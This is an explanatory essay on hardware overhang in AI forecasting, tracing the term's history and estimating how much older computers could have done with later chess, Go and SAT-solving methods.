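# Historical cases where computing hardware waited for the methods to use it

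## What is a hardware overhang, and how can a past one be detected?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a hardware overhang is a situation in which computers are more powerful than existing software can make use of. Chess is a small, well-studied example. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an August 2020 post by the blogger hippke, estimates that a home computer with a 1994 processor could have played at Kasparov's level if it had run Stockfish 8, a chess program that wasn't written until the 2010s.

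People who study the future of AI are interested in such cases because the same may be true of tasks that computers do badly today, or only at great expense. If somebody found a better method, it would run immediately on machines already in the world's data centres. We need a few terms to discuss how often this happened in the past and how large the gap was.

### Compute and algorithmic progress

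Compute means the amount of calculation a task uses, or the capacity of hardware to do it. The usual unit in AI is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is a total, like litres, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, like litres per minute. A chip running at a trillion FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in a day, and a chip a tenth as fast performs the same number in ten days. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of the compute used to discover new AI methods, distinguishes the total from the rate because researchers who face a limit on hardware speed can run their hardware for longer. Writers discussing older machines often use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, instead.

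AI developers use training compute once, to create a model by adjusting its internal numbers against many examples. Each later use of the model takes running compute. For neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples), hippke points out that training takes orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute than running. Much of the worry about overhangs comes from this asymmetry, because whoever has the hardware to train a system can use it to run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

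Algorithmic progress is the fall over time, due to better methods rather than better hardware, in the compute needed to reach a fixed result. Gains in software efficiency apply to the whole stock of existing compute, while gains in hardware efficiency apply only to new hardware, a difference that *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes in its equations. If someone finds a way to do a calculation in a tenth of the operations, every suitable computer already in use becomes ten times as good at that calculation.

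### Three meanings of one word

"Overhang" has no agreed definition. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that some friends of the writer gave several different answers when asked what the term meant. It advises people to define the term whenever they use it, or to avoid it.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines an overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. The owners could switch that hardware to AI, so as soon as one powerful system existed, there would probably be many. The plain term "hardware overhang" suits this meaning best. The entry also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful system is very expensive and such systems stay rare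 for a time.

LessWrong's reference entry for "computing overhang" describes a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. hippke similarly defines it as sufficient compute with suboptimal algorithms. A better name for the quantity involved is unused headroom, the factor by which later methods cut the compute a task needs on hardware that already existed. Large headroom makes a surplus of machines more likely, but either can exist without the other. Even with perfectly efficient methods, if a system takes a lot of compute to train and little to run, the hardware available when it arrives could run many copies. A task can also have enormous headroom when nobody needs to perform it many times.

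Another kind is the pause overhang, which Jeffrey Heninger discusses sceptically in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Suppose a government banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely. If chips kept improving during the ban, developers could train new systems immediately afterwards with far more compute than anyone could have used before it. In this case, training compute accumulates because of a policy, whether or not anyone finds a better method.

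The friends in the LessWrong post leaned towards another reading, that an overhang means the hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post's author thinks this concept is useless, because very little hardware might be enough with arbitrarily good methods. Any attempt to measure an overhang therefore has to specify the methods as well as the hardware.

### Where the idea came from

In the 1990s, the more common complaint was that AI lacked hardware. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) put the human brain's computing power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, compared 1970s computers with insects, and concluded that AI could not possibly have succeeded on those machines. Bostrom estimated that the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008. One did in 2005, and in a postscript that October, Bostrom wrote that there seemed to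 have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years.

Participants in online debates about AI were using the phrase "hardware overhang" by December 2008. One use referred to the gap between processors that ran at two billion cycles a second and neurons that fire about a hundred times a second. Nobody knew how to use that extra speed to produce thinking. The phrase is therefore older than the paper usually credited with the idea, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), though that paper seems to contain the first full argument based on it.

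Several AI researchers argued, in various forms, that hardware would soon provide cheap processing power beyond that of the brain, that the software for human-level AI would follow within about two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Sandberg summarised a reply to this argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). The reply disputes the step from hardware to software, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress depends on a series of rare insights, each of which has to wait for the one before. In that case, 10,000 people working for a year likely cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten.

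If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies, and further progress can go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have kept improving long after it became sufficient, so whoever finds the last insight can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg concluded that an early arrival of human-level AI should be fairly gradual and a late one very sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

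The idea spread quickly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, soon spoke of a "massive hardware overhang" that grew with every year the problem stayed unsolved, in remarks reproduced in *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) listed computing overhang and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, as two things that might make the transition to machine control sudden. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, used the term "hardware overhang" and brought the argument to many more readers. It treats the speed of progress as effort divided by difficulty, and suggests that the difficulty could be low for hardware because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines.

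*Superintelligence 6*, the notes and comments of an online reading group on the book, contains an early objection. If hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, a project should have used up most easy improvements, including extra hardware, before reaching human level. The objection is much weaker if the right method does not work at all until its last piece is in place, and history can help show whether methods arrive that way.

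### The test

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper that models future AI development, tracks the compute that available infrastructure can supply and the compute that a given capability requires, which falls as algorithms improve. To study a past case, one can fix a level of performance, work out how much compute each generation of methods needs to reach it, and find the first year in which hardware that powerful existed. This means comparing the compute that a later method needs with the compute that was available in earlier years.

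Suppose the task is to draw up a timetable for a large school within an hour. A programmer first does this in 2000, with a method that needs a computer of 1,000 MIPS. In 2010 another programmer finds a method that produces an equally good timetable, also within an hour, on a computer of 10 MIPS. Computers of that speed first went on sale in 1990. The unused headroom is 1,000 divided by 10, a factor of 100. The lag is the number of years between the first hardware able to do the task and the first time somebody did the task on hardware of that power. Here it is twenty years, from 1990 to 2010.

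The lag is different from the ten years between 1990 and 2000, which is how much sooner the school could have had its timetable if somebody had known the better method. In chess, the lag was about two decades, from the 1994 processor to the program that could exploit it. But the better method could have brought a computer's victory only three years sooner, because IBM won with Deep Blue in 1997 by using a much bigger machine to make up for a cruder method.

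Headroom converts into years of hardware progress by a short formula:

years = doubling time × log₂(headroom)

A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings. If computer speed doubles every eighteen months, as in the version of Moore's law that Bostrom used in 1998, those doublings take about ten years, the gap between the 1990 and 2000 machines in the example. They would take just under seven years at one doubling a year, and about thirteen at one every two years. Bostrom noted that the actual pace had varied between those rates, so the factor is a more reliable measure of an overhang than the number of years.

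### How the test can mislead

The result depends on the best method found so far, and a better one may still be found. The measured headroom is therefore a lower bound, and the hardware became sufficient no later than the year the test gives. There must still be some minimum hardware requirement, since, as hippke remarks, no algorithm, however good, will drive a car on an Atari.

A more serious problem is that early hardware may have been able to run a method but not to produce it. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) lists several links between hardware and software, including that faster machines let researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in a given time. Some of the twenty years in the timetable example might therefore be the time it took for computers to become fast enough for researchers to discover the 2010 method, and better ideas in 1990 would not have shortened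 that wait. The problem is more acute for methods that require training. Hippke would have liked to train a neural network on modern machines and run it on a very old one. If that worked, it would prove that the old computer could have run the network, but not that anyone could have trained it at the time.

How much this matters varies by case, and the best guide is the hardware the discoverers used. For recent AI, the constraint may be fairly loose. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines what share of known innovations researchers could still have developed under various compute limits, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

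Speed may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the chess estimate, hippke slowed the program down but kept its working memory constant, and admits that this may be unrealistic for very old machines. Some older computers could not run a large neural network at any speed, because it would not fit in memory. Bostrom's estimates for simulating a brain show how a better method can change which resource is the limit. Speed is scarcer than memory if every neuron is simulated separately. Simulating neurons in blocks of a thousand cuts the required speed a thousandfold, to perhaps a tenth of the speed that would match the required memory, so memory becomes the limit (although Bostrom expected that programmers could reduce the memory as well). Data can also be the limit, since a method that learns from millions of examples was no use before anyone had collected them.

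Finally, the measured lag depends heavily on whether hardware counts as existing when the first machine is built or when researchers can afford one. Bostrom's dates for brain-scale hardware referred to the world's best experimental supercomputers, and he allowed up to another decade before AI researchers would have such machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Bostrom quotes, described AI researchers using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Computing power per dollar rose steeply over the period, but spending per machine fell just as fast, so AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS for several decades. Anyone who dates the hardware by the most powerful machine of the time will find a long lag in those years and may attribute it to missing ideas, even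 though researchers could not have afforded that machine.

The combined speed of many small computers can overstate what they can do together. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, while one project hoped to get 10 trillion from 100,000 volunteers' computers over the internet. But Bostrom says this approach works best for jobs that split easily into parts, such as breaking a code by trying every key. Running separate copies of a finished program also splits easily, provided each computer has enough memory to hold a copy. Training a single large network is much harder to spread across computers, because the parts have to keep exchanging results.

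## How strong would chess and Go programs have been on older computers?

Chess suits this kind of test unusually well because programs have played full games since 1957 and the game has a common scale of strength. A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. The sequences branch like a tree, so programmers call each position a node. They call a single move by one player a ply. The computation required rises steeply with depth. In an example from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a program with ten possible moves at each turn must score 10,000 positions to look four plies ahead and a million to look six plies ahead.

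Chess positions usually offer 20 to 40 moves, so a good program has to ignore most of them. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the program cuts off branches that look bad, searches doubtful ones to a shallower depth, and follows important moves such as checks further. At a search depth of 50, version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per ply on average, or roughly 640 million positions in total (1.5⁵⁰). A program that tried 30 moves at every ply would search about as many positions in only six plies. Because it searches selectively, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a plain search would have found sooner.

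The common scale is the Elo rating, a number that predicts results from the difference between two players. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four, and one rated 500 points above wins about 95%. Ratings can only be compared among players who have played one another or are linked through common opponents. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2,850.

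IBM relied mainly on hardware to reach that level. Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess, and together they examined about 200 million positions a second. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position, so a single chip did the work of a supercomputer running 100 billion instructions a second.

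### Stockfish 8 on a home computer of the 1990s

In the 2020 experiment *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke slowed Stockfish 8 by limiting how many positions it could search in a game. About 10,000 simulated matches, against slower copies of itself and against older programs, gave a rating for each speed. Hippke then used old benchmark results to convert speeds into MIPS, and MIPS into calendar years. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS. A 1994 home computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor could just reach that speed, at about 70 MIPS. The gap between new and old software was two or three orders of magnitude in compute at its widest. It narrowed on the slower machines of the 386 generation, where no program can search enough positions to play really well.

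In July 2021 hippke repeated the exercise in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time counting positions per second, because MIPS is only a rough guide to how fast a processor runs Stockfish. Hippke started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3,302 on CCRL, a rating list for chess programs. Games on that list allow 15 minutes for 40 moves, or 22.5 seconds a move. In that time, the processor in question searched about 17.5 million positions. Hippke had the program play a copy of itself with half as much time, noted how many rating points the slower copy lost, and kept halving the time, twelve times in all. The table shows some of the steps. Its last two columns divide the positions per move by two different thinking times.

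| Positions per move | Elo | Positions per second needed at 22.5 seconds a move | Positions per second needed at 180 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | 777,000 | 97,000 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 48,500 | 6,100 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 12,100 | 1,500 |
| 136,500 | 2,977 | 6,100 | 760 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 3,000 | 380 |
| 34,100 | 2,716 | 1,500 | 190 |
| 17,100 | 2,439 | 760 | 95 |
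| 4,300 | 1,903 | 190 | 24 |

The returns to compute diminish sharply. Stockfish lost only 97 points over the first four halvings and 899 over the last four. Part of the flattening at the top comes from the rating scale itself, because two very strong programs draw nearly all their games. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, where the winner is clearly better but the result implies a rating difference of only about 60 points.

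From these figures, hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 computer, and that PC programs actually reached that level in about 2006. In the first version, the same comparison gave a gap of about 15 years. The revised gap was at most 10 years.

### What thinking time and rating lists do to the date

It is easy to check the date by hand, and the published figures point to an earlier one. The table has Stockfish 8 at about 2,800 with 68,300 positions a move. At 22.5 seconds a move that is 3,000 positions a second. Hippke lists two old processors on either side of this speed: a 33 MHz 386 from 1989, which managed 1,000 a second, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, which managed 6,200. Kasparov's exact rating needs slightly more, perhaps 3,700. So the hardware arrived around 1993, if the benchmarks are right, which is closer to hippke's first answer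 than to the second. (Hippke warns that the matching of speeds to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few.)

The thinking time matters more. Kasparov and Deep Blue each had two hours for 40 moves, or 180 seconds a move, eight times as long as the rating list allows. With that much time, Stockfish 8 needs to search only about 460 positions a second to match Kasparov, less than half the speed of the 1989 machine, a 386. The 386 would search 180,000 positions in 180 seconds, which corresponds to about 3,000 Elo in the table. Taken at face value, these figures mean that hardware was fast enough to match Kasparov by 1989 or earlier.

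The rating lists add another uncertainty. Hippke took Stockfish's rating from CCRL and those of older PC programs from a Swedish list, the SSDF, which rates programs by having them play one another on standard hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Neither list measures programs against Kasparov, and the Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible now to place their program on the human scale. The two lists may also be inconsistent. The Swedish ratings that hippke used put Shredder 9, a leading program of 2005, above the best humans, but CCRL rated it 2,725 in 2014, some way below them. If CCRL's ratings are generally lower, Stockfish would reach Kasparov's level with fewer positions than the table suggests.

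Matches between versions of the same program also exaggerate differences. The Stockfish team measured a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 by playing them against each other, but the gap is only 379 on CCRL, which includes many other programs. Hippke's table is based on Stockfish playing slower copies of itself. The real losses from slower hardware may therefore be smaller than those in the table, which would again make the old machines stronger.

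The choice of thinking time changes the date more than any of this does. Around Kasparov's level, Stockfish loses about 105 points on average each time its compute is halved, so an error of 200 points in the ratings changes the required speed by a factor of three or four. Going from 22.5 to 180 seconds of thinking time changes the required speed by a factor of eight, or four and a half years of hardware progress at one doubling every eighteen months.

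Memory is probably a smaller problem than it looks. Chess programs keep a table of positions they have already searched, and modern ones often give it 128 megabytes or more, which was possible but uncommon on machines of the 486 era. Hippke reports that the table's size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, though that applies to modern settings. A search of 68,000 positions also has far fewer results to store than a search of 17 million. Stockfish 8 may also be able to run faster on old processors, since hippke had to use versions compiled for reduced instruction sets and guessed that rewriting the program for such a machine might make it a few times faster.

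It is less clear that programmers of the early 1990s could have produced Stockfish 8. Its developers find improvements by testing, and they typically need tens of thousands of games to measure small differences between strong programs. At 22.5 seconds a move, a game of 40 moves a side takes half an hour, so 10,000 games would have occupied one home computer for about seven months. Faster games and more machines would have helped, and many individual ideas in the program could surely have come earlier. But the developers' method of telling good ideas from bad ones depended on hardware that did not exist in 1993.

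### Old software on new hardware

Hippke's second post was partly a reply to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a better version of the experiment. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano separates progress due to better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The third is hard to separate from the other two because programmers in 1995 wrote for the machines they had, so comparisons on modern hardware disadvantage their programs and comparisons on old hardware disadvantage modern ones.

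Christiano therefore proposed two matches. In the first, both programs start on the old hardware, and the tester reduces the new program's compute until it no longer beats the old one. In the second, both start on the new hardware, and the tester increases the old program's compute until it catches up. Researchers have also applied this design, called a time-leap test, to programs that solve logic problems.

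For the first match, Christiano chose Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, and used hippke's measurements to compare it with Stockfish 8. With the later software, an entrant could have won that championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. An entrant running the old software on later hardware could have won while spending less than a thousandth as much on compute. So for matching the 1995 champion's play, hardware contributed several times more than software over the following two decades. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, which would take about eight and a half years at eighteen months each, reasonably close to hippke's ten-year gap.

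The same comparison with Deep Blue gives a factor of more than 400,000. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions, while Stockfish 8 matches Kasparov's rating in the table with roughly 80,000. This ratio is not an exact measure of efficiency, because the two systems did different work on each position. The estimated room for improvement in 1990s chess software is therefore a factor of 50 if measured from the best PC program, or several hundred thousand if measured from IBM's special-purpose machine. Fritz is the fairer comparison for estimating what better software would have done for ordinary computers.

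Old programs, by contrast, cannot reach modern strength with any practical amount of computing power. Hippke tried to measure the gap in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, using Rebel 6, a program from a series that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. On a modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 games against the current Stockfish, so measuring the gap would take far more games. Hippke calculated that Rebel should draw about one game in 2,200, based on published ratings of 2,415 for Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium and 3,544 for Stockfish 13. This calculation does not account for Rebel's faster hardware in the test.

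One reason is that better pruning slows the growth of the search tree. Suppose an old program's tree grows fivefold with each extra ply and a new program's grows by a factor of 1.5. Ten times more compute then lets the old program search about one and a half plies deeper and the new program nearly six. Better pruning is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage grows with the compute available. It may help little on a slow machine but become essential on a fast one.

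Hippke matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Over those eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Giving Stockfish 3 that eightfold speedup closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on the measure of the gap, and hippke attributed the rest to better algorithms. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, so the factor of 32 might be different in slower games.

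*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes a match played to test two strong players' claim that chess programs were improving only because computers were getting faster. Silver ran Komodo 8, then one of the best programs, on a smartphone from 2013. Its opponent, Deep Shredder 10 from 2006, ran on a top desktop processor that could run Komodo about 50 times faster than the phone did. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are too few for a reliable rating, the 2006 program may not have made full use of a 2014 processor, and Silver was writing for the company that sold Komodo. Even so, if hardware had been the only source of progress, Shredder should have won easily with a fiftyfold advantage.

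These results help to explain why published estimates of software's share of chess progress differ so much:

- VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, reports a test by Bob Hyatt, the author of the program Crafty. On equal hardware, Crafty had gained 360 points in the 15 years to 2010. Hyatt valued each doubling of computer speed at about 80 points, so a thousandfold increase in speed was worth about 800, and software accounted for roughly a third of the total.
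- Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, puts the contribution of hardware at about half, from what the report calls very noisy estimates.
- Thompson and colleagues fitted a line to the ratings of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times more compute went with 242 more Elo points, and differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in strength.

The last figure is weaker evidence than the experiments, even though it seems to show that software mattered little. Compute and software both improved steadily over those six decades, so a line fitted to compute alone also includes much of the effect of better software. Engineers have shown by experiment that more compute improves performance, which Thompson and colleagues cite to defend a causal reading, but this does not establish how much of the historical gain came from each source. Hyatt and hippke held one factor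 fixed. Their shares still differ, partly because Crafty and Stockfish are different programs and partly because each doubling of speed now adds less strength than it did in the 1990s.

### Programs that use neural networks

Stockfish 8 scores positions using rules written by people, while Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network trained on games the program played against itself. In hippke's 2020 test, Leela reached about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament pace, and Stockfish 8 needed only about half as much compute for the same rating. Leela loses strength faster than Stockfish 8 as machines get slower, especially without a GPU (graphics processing unit, a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel).

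Still, 3,000 is above Kasparov's rating, so a home computer from the time of the Deep Blue match could apparently have run a neural network good enough to beat him. But training that network took modern hardware, so Christiano compared Fritz with Stockfish 8 and left out later versions that contain a neural network.

Those versions also affect how to interpret the match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Since version 12, Stockfish has scored positions with a small network that an ordinary processor can evaluate in less than a millionth of a second, but the developers use GPUs to train it. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal thought that this network needs more memory than any 1997 PC had. Some of the 32-fold gain between 2013 and 2021 therefore came from computation done in advance to train the network, and a clever programmer with only the older hardware could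 not have achieved that part.

### Go and the random games of 1993

The methods that worked in chess failed in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround territory. A player can have up to 361 legal moves, and the effect of a move may not show until 50 or 100 moves later. The larger problem was judging who is ahead, because counting pieces gives a fair idea in chess but is nearly useless in Go. For decades, programmers entered thousands of patterns by hand, and the resulting programs played like weak amateurs. Go players measure strength in kyu grades, which run from about 30 for a beginner down to 1, and then in dan grades, which count upwards from 1.

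*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) describes Gobble, a program that played hundreds of almost random games from the current position to the end, where scoring is just counting, and then chose the move with the best average result. Brügmann acknowledged that this approach may sound ridiculous. Apart from the rules, the program's only Go knowledge was a ban on filling in eyes, the protected spaces that keep a group of stones alive. On a small 9 by 9 board it played at about 25 kyu, better than a human beginner but well below the pattern-based programs.

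The method needs many games because the results of random games vary so much. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games. If results typically vary by 100 points, finding the value of a move to within one point takes about 10,000 games. Brügmann developed Gobble on a PC with a 16 MHz 286 processor, which took about a minute to play several hundred games. An IBM workstation played as many in a few seconds.

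Ten years later, Bouzy and Helmstetter's *Developments on Monte Carlo Go* used 2 GHz computers that played 7,000 to 10,000 random games a second on the small board, roughly a thousand times as many as Brügmann's PC. Raising the number of random games per move from 1,000 to 10,000 improved one of their programs by about 13 points, but raising it to 100,000 added only 3 more. Their two programs played about evenly with Indigo, a program built on Go knowledge, but lost to GnuGo, a stronger program of the same kind, by more than 30 points on average. On the full board, where a game took about three hours, GnuGo won by an average of 83 points over seven games.

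Bouzy and Helmstetter also tried combining random games with a search tree by evaluating each move together with each possible reply. This made the program play slightly worse. An empty 9×9 board has 81 × 80 = 6,480 such pairs, so each pair gets only a few games and its average is noisy. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest average for the program, but that average is often lowest only by chance. They calculated that the best-looking of eleven equally good moves appears better than it is by about one and a half times the typical error.

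In 2006, researchers found a way to build the tree gradually. This is Monte Carlo tree search, which Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, describe in detail. Each simulated game begins at the current position and follows the tree for as long as it can. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position and plays random moves to the end. It then updates the average result of every tree position on the path. A common rule, called UCT, chooses the next move inside the tree by the highest value of

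average result + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, n is the number that tried this particular move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose one move has won 55 of 100 simulations and another 5 of 10, and c is 0.5. The first move scores 0.55 + 0.11 = 0.66, and the second scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84, so the program tries the second one again because it knows less about it. If that move keeps losing, its value soon falls and the program returns to the first. Most simulations therefore go to the promising moves, and no single unlucky average decides the result.

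Gelly and Silver added two refinements, and their program MoGo became the first to reach dan level on the small board and the first to beat a professional there. Other programs based on tree search later reached dan level on the full board.

### Could a computer of the 1990s have run the Go programs of 2006?

There is no equivalent of hippke's experiment for Go, but the speeds reported for the earlier programs allow a rough estimate. Brügmann's workstation played roughly 100 to 150 random games a second, or 6,000 to 9,000 a minute, which is close to the 10,000 per move that Bouzy and Helmstetter considered a good compromise. Judging by clock speed alone, a 1997 home computer with a 300 MHz processor could have played more than 1,000 a second and reached 10,000 in under ten seconds. Tree search would probably have been useful on such machines, at least on the small board. MoGo would have been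 weaker than in 2006, though not helpless, because its simulated games were more careful than purely random ones and took longer.

The full board is much harder. Random games there take about four and a half times as long, and Bouzy and Helmstetter used 50,000 of them per move. The 1993 workstation would have needed around half an hour for each move, and the 1997 home computer between two and four minutes. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gain 246 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. By that rule, a program on a machine a hundred times slower would be rated about 490 points lower and would lose about 94% of its games against a copy on the faster machine.

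Tree search probably came 13 years after Gobble partly because no one had thought of it and partly because hardware was too slow. Brügmann's 286 could not play enough random games to show what the method was worth, and pattern-based programs were the better choice on that machine. Slow hardware was less of an obstacle on the small board by the late 1990s, but faster machines also made the idea easier to find by shortening tests. Even in 2003, one small-board game with the two-ply search took about two hours, so a 100-game test match would take more than a week.

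Differences in compute account for 49% of the variation in the strength of Go programs since 1990, compared with 88% in chess. Estimates of strength based on compute are typically off by about 400 Elo points in Go and 180 in chess. New methods such as tree search would produce this kind of scatter, but Go ratings are also less precise because Thompson and colleagues had to infer many of them from handicap games against people.

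Neural networks later widened the gap again. A commenter on Christiano's proposal described how KataGo, a free Go program, holds a rank of 5 dan on an online server while running on a single processor core and simulating just one continuation per move. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters of computers. Because KataGo's search methods are fairly old, the commenter concluded that Go programs improved so much because new hardware had finally made it practical to train large networks, which is almost the opposite of the usual conclusion about overhangs.

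## What did old computers gain from new logic and planning software?

Programs that solve logic and planning problems give clearer evidence than KataGo of what 1990s computers could have done with better ideas alone, because most of them need no training. Nobody could have trained KataGo's network on the hardware of that time. For a logic or planning program, a programmer writes a search method, and the program applies it to whatever problem a user supplies. Researchers in this field have also kept many of their old programs and test problems, and one group collected old computers.

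### Satisfiability and integer programming

The satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether the variables in a logical formula can take values, true or false, that make the whole formula true. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may each come to a meeting. At least one of Ann and Bob has to be there, Ann will come only if Carol does, and Bob and Carol refuse to sit in the same room. With one letter for each person's attendance, the formula is

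(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause must be true. If Ann comes, Carol must come too and Bob must stay away, which satisfies all three clauses. A program could also find this by trying all eight combinations, but each extra variable doubles the number, and 40 variables have about 1.1 trillion. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that better methods exist. An algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 takes roughly 1.618ⁿ steps for n variables when no clause has more than three of them. For 40 variables that is about 230 million steps, nearly 5,000 times fewer than trying every combination.

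Planning problems usually involve quantities. A linear program asks for the best values of some quantities under limits that are simple weighted sums, and an integer program also requires some or all of the values to be whole numbers. Take a workshop that makes chairs and shelves and earns the same on each. A chair needs two hours of sawing and one of painting, a shelf needs one hour of sawing and two of painting, and the workshop has five hours a day for each job. With x chairs and y shelves, the aim is to make x + y as large as possible while

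2x + y ≤ 5 (sawing) and x + 2y ≤ 5 (painting)

If fractions of an item counted, the best plan would be to make 1⅔ of each, or 3⅓ items in total. Rounding up to two of each would take six hours of sawing, which is more than the day allows. Rounding down to one of each gives only two items, but there is time to make two chairs and one shelf.

The standard way to solve such a problem is branch and bound. The program first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the linear program. It then picks a fractional value, here x = 1⅔, and splits the problem into a branch with x ≤ 1 and a branch with x ≥ 2, because no whole number lies in between. It repeats this process on each branch and drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. The workshop's problem needs only one split, but large problems can need millions. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming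 Computation* (Bixby, 2012) lists some users of the method from the 1960s, including British Petroleum, which used it to plan refinery investments, and Britain's National Coal Board, which used it to choose which mines to close.

### A race between old and new SAT solvers

SAT solvers changed a great deal in the late 1990s. The older kind guesses a variable's value, works out what follows, and goes back to try the other value when it reaches a contradiction. The newer kind also traces which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a clause ruling out that combination, so the search doesn't try it again. Programmers combined this clause learning with data structures that avoid rechecking most of the formula after each guess, and with better rules for choosing the next variable.

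*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared solvers about two decades apart, using a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and a 2019 server with 2.6 GHz Xeon processors. Each solver had up to 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many each one solved.

| Solver | On the 1999 machine | On the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
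| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver on the old machine solved 106 problems, while the best old solver on the new machine solved 93. New software on new hardware solved 195, so neither kind of progress achieved nearly as much alone as the two did together. Software's narrow lead disappears if we count every problem solved by at least one of a team's three solvers, because both teams then reach 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, and that there was no clear winner.

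Newer hardware helped some solvers much more than others. Grasp gained almost nothing from a machine twenty years newer, while siege went from solving 37 problems to 93. MapleSat19, which had won the 2019 competition for SAT solvers, came first on the new machine, but on the old one it solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose. The researchers had no good explanation for this, though they suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern processors. This resembles chess, where software improved partly by being adapted to bigger computers.

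Fichte and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other sets of problems. They rejected one collection from the early 1990s because Glucose solved nearly every problem in it in under a second. They also rejected the full archive of recent competitions because some of its problems were too large to load on the old machine. They chose a sample of competition problems from 2009 and 2012, of varying difficulty. This is a sensible compromise, but the problems had to be within reach of old solvers and old hardware, so the test could not include the tasks for which people most needed both better solvers and better hardware.

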